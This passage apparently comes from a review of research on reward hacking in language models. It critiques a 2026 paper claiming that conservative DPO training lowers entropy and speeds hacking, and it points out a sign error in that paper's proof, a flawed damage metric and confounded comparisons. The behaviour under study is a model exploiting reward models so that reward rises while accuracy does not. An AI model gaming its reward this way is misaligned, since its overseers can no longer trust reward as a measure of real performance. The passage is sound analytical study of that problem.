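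This experiment comes close to changing entropy without changing the task. But the reward was a coin flip, so no strategy could earn more than another and the policy had nothing to exploit. To test the effect on hacking, researchers would have to vary clipping in the same way on a task with a real loophole. Even then, they would have to separate the effect of entropy from that of larger and less stable updates.

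### Do policies with less entropy hack faster?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that changing a policy's entropy changes how much it hacks. It argues that conservative training, which keeps a model close to its starting point, can lower the model's entropy and make it quicker to hack a reward later.

They first trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The copies differed in β, which controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point. Each copy then practised school mathematics problems, with rewards from three smaller models trained to predict human preferences. Sahoo and colleagues compared these rewards with the share of correct answers. Their measure of hacking damage adds up the periods when the reward, relative to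 its starting value, was ahead of accuracy:

| β | Hacking damage | Disagreement among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage increased nearly fivefold, and the most conservative copy crossed the hacking threshold first. But all three copies started this second stage with nearly the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82. Contrary to the proposed explanation, entropy then fell by about 0.004 in the least conservative copy and rose by about 0.0025 in the most conservative one. The experiment therefore did not produce the entropy collapse that was supposed to cause the extra hacking.

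The paper's theoretical argument is also inconsistent, because its proposition states that entropy stays the same or falls as β increases, but its proof derives that entropy stays the same or rises. The proof treats β as a temperature, so a larger β weakens the reward's influence, which leaves the policy more varied if all responses were equally likely to begin with.

Language models do not start with equally likely responses, and neither direction holds for them in general. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), as before, and its entropy changes with β at the rate

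dH/dβ = (1/β²) · [ Cov(ln π_ref, r) + Var(r)/β ]

The covariance, which the proof leaves out, is negative when the reward favours responses that the starting model considers unlikely. If it is negative enough, entropy falls as β rises. Suppose the starting model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and one of them earns a reward of 1 while the other earns nothing. The policy's entropy is then:

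| β | If the likely answer earns the reward | If the unlikely answer earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 1.000 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 2.379 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Conservative training can thus raise or lower entropy, depending on what it rewards. Sahoo and colleagues measured a very slight fall in entropy, which is possible but does not follow from their proof.

The damage figures are also hard to interpret. The measure divides both the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. For the least conservative copy, the gap between the two fell to about −3 million, most likely because this copy got no answers right in its first batch, so a later accuracy of about 36% became an enormous relative improvement. The measure ignores negative gaps, so this counted as no damage. Much of the difference between the copies could therefore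 come from their scores on the first batch alone.

Three values would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues used β to set both the strength of the DPO training and the KL penalty in the second stage. The penalty was proportional to β, so before an adjustment for each batch, it was nearly eight times as strong for the most conservative copy as for the least. Even with a sound measure of damage, the comparison could not separate the effect of starting entropy from that of the penalty.
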